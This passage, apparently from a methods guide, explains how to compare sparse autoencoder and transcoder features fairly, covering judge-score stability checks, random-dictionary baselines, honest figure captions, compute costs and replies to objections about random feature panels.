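The checklist's five fields correspond to the sources of variation in the experiments behind it, so none covers the judge. None covers the sampling frame or how features are drawn either, so a paper could complete all five after picking its features by hand. A comparison of two methods should also report all three.

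The second tool is a Stability Check. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing one factor. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend new random draws as the default, because they are the cheapest kind of repetition and often reveal the most instability. A metric passes if it meets two thresholds:

- an ICC of at least 0.5;
- a top-k Jaccard lift of at least 2.

Suppose the ICC for a single draw is 0.42 for the SAE features and 0.45 for the transcoder features. Both fail. The average of three draws is more reliable than one draw, by the standard formula

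reliability of the average = 3 × ICC ÷ (1 + 2 × ICC)

which gives 0.68 and 0.71. The researcher should still report the failure and avoid ranking features on one draw. But it doesn't invalidate the main result, because errors in single features largely cancel out over 300 of them. If researchers rejected every metric that failed across draws, they would have none left from van der Ben and colleagues' own experiments, where the highest ICC across draws was 0.35.

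The lift threshold has the opposite weakness of being very easy to pass. Suppose we take the ten highest-scoring SAE features from each of three draws, and the three pairs of lists have one, zero and two features in common. The average Jaccard similarity is 0.055, and random lists of ten from 300 features would average about 0.017, so the lift is 3.2. The lists pass comfortably, although a pair shares only one feature in ten on average. Reporting the number of shared features along with the lift is more informative.

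Van der Ben and colleagues say that a reliable comparison has to pass both thresholds, but that passing doesn't guarantee validity. A judge that consistently rewards vague descriptions could still pass. The researcher also has to run the check on each method separately, because the features of two dictionaries don't correspond. The check therefore can't show whether the gap between the methods is stable, and the researcher should also report the gap for each draw.

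### A protocol for random dictionaries

Appendix J of the paper by Korznikov and colleagues contains a minimal protocol for anyone who claims that standard metrics show a new SAE design has learned meaningful features:

1. Train three frozen baselines alongside the new design, with identical data and settings. For the frozen decoder, draw the starting vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. For the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder, draw them uniformly from all directions.
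2. Evaluate the new design and all three baselines on the same metrics that support the claim.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without reducing them to one pass or fail.

The protocol has no numerical threshold. Korznikov and colleagues say only that a design has stronger evidence of genuine feature learning if it substantially outperforms the baselines. They also say the same approach can be applied to transcoders, which they didn't test.

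In the invented comparison, following this protocol would mean training at least six more dictionaries, three for each method, to test whether learning the directions and activation patterns made the features clearer. The claim in the plan doesn't depend on this, so the researcher can reasonably leave the extra dictionaries out. They become necessary if the researcher also claims that either method has found the model's real features.

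A large gap wouldn't prove that either, because the metric could be measuring something else. Tests with known answers provide better evidence, and *Sparse Transformer* includes one that compares transcoders with SAEs. Every output of its MLP block is a sparse sum of known vectors, as SAEs assume. Transcoders still beat SAEs on every metric in every configuration, over several sparsity levels, three sparsity rules and three seeds. The SAEs' average similarity to the true output vectors was only 0.37 to 0.47. This is a good reason to take transcoders seriously, though ordinary language models may not have this sparse structure.

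### Figures and captions

Readers remember figures better than tables of rates, so the figures need rules of their own.

- Include a random panel for each method, with the same number of features, a fixed seed and no replacements.
- Label any other example as the best, median or worst case, and state the score used to rank it. Choose the cases on one draw and print their scores from another.
- State the selection rule in the caption.
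- Give readers access to all the features, including those that failed.

Published papers already do some of this. For one figure, Paulo and colleagues took a sentence from their dataset and four tokens at different positions in it, then randomly picked features that were active on those tokens in different layers. They describe this procedure in the caption and add that the features had high activations but were not chosen for their descriptions or scores. The figure shows eight features, each with its description and its detection and fuzzing scores. One description, with scores of 0.95 and 0.88, is of feminine pronouns and nouns. Another, with scores of 0.68 and 0.56, covers nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", which is nearly every noun. Someone hand-picking features would probably have left the second one out. The caption doesn't include a seed, though, or an explanation of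 how the researchers chose the sentence and the tokens.

Selected examples can also be presented honestly if the paper reports how typical they are or how they were chosen. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows how well one neuron's activation predicts when the matching transcoder feature is active, and states that the example is at about the 88th percentile, so readers know that most pairs match less closely. Guo and colleagues disclose more in the caption to their example about Turkey. They say that they wrote the selection rule after the main analyses, that only one case was eligible, and that the rule required their own way of selecting features to perform best.

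Bricken and colleagues put a "Browse All Features" link at the top of their paper. Neuronpedia, the public feature browser, covers many models, including Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B. Readers can open a feature by its index number or jump to a random one. Random jumps give each reader a sample that the researchers did not choose. A printed panel is still useful because it lets everyone discuss the same features.

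Here is a bad caption for the invented comparison:

> Representative features. Transcoder features (left) capture clean, human-readable concepts, while SAE features (right) are noisier.

The word "representative" makes a claim about the whole dictionary without any rule to support it, and the caption tells readers what to see before they look. A good caption would be:

> For each method, we drew eight features at random from the 300 we scored, using seed 4127, and kept all eight. Each row shows a feature's strongest passage, its median passage and one from its weakest tenth. Six of the eight transcoder features and five of the eight SAE features passed our test, compared with 76 and 66 per cent in the full samples. The supplement contains all 600 features.

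### What it costs and what to cut

With 300 features, two methods and three draws, the main comparison needs 1,800 descriptions. The judge classifies 30 passages for each description, or 54,000 in total. The random control adds 600 descriptions and the comparison at equal damage adds 300, bringing the total to 2,700. If each description takes about 2,500 tokens to write and score, the total is about 7 million tokens, which is a modest job for a language model. At three minutes per description, a person would need 90 hours for the main comparison alone.

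Training is likely to take longer than scoring. The comparison uses nine dictionaries: six for the main result, one for equal damage and two for the random network. Training them would take four and a half days on one processor, at the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues report. Their frozen baselines would add three days.

The researcher can first cut the repeated draws, keeping all 300 features per method but giving only 100 of them three draws and the rest one. This reduces the main comparison from 1,800 descriptions to 1,000 and still allows a stability check. The pass mark should then apply to each feature's first draw, because an average of three draws is less noisy than a single score.

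It is better to cut repeat scorings than to cut features. With an ICC of 0.42, scoring 300 features once takes as many descriptions as scoring 100 features three times, but the margin of error on the average is about a quarter smaller.

Another way to save money is to use a cheaper model to write the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored little better than Llama 3.1 70B's, and that asking the model to reason step by step added cost without much improvement. These models date from 2024, so the check is worth repeating on a few dozen features. Using a cheaper judge is riskier, because smaller judges gave lower scores and might hide a real difference between the methods.

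The random control should be one of the last steps a researcher cuts from the protocol. Without it, the researcher in this example could easily have credited the 10-point lead to what the transcoders revealed about the model.

### Two objections

Some researchers will object that random panels are uninformative. Many random features are dull, such as one for a single common word, and a page of them shows little of what a method can do. Small panels are also poor evidence about which method is better. If the true pass rates were 66 per cent for the SAE and 76 per cent for the transcoder, and each panel had eight features, the SAE's panel would contain more passing features 23 per cent of the time, and the two would tie another 20 per cent of the time.

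Readers should therefore not judge the methods by comparing two panels, but a panel does show what kinds of features the rates count. A rate of 76 per cent means something different if most of the passing features respond to single words rather than ideas, and eight random features will often be enough to show this. If the method has also found something remarkable, the paper can show it separately, labelled as a selected example.

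Researchers can still explore under a fixed plan, because it restricts only the final test. This answers the other objection, that researchers often find the interesting features by browsing and can't plan for what they haven't imagined. For example, they can browse one SAE and one transcoder, notice that the transcoder seems better on verbs, and then test this on dictionaries trained with new seeds. They can report features they find along the way as exploratory results.

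The plan itself can also have flaws. The judge may misread code, or the pass mark may be so low that nearly every feature passes. A pilot with 20 features per method, all excluded from the main sample, will catch many such problems before the researcher posts the plan. If a problem appears later, the researcher can change the plan, explain why, and report the results under both versions.
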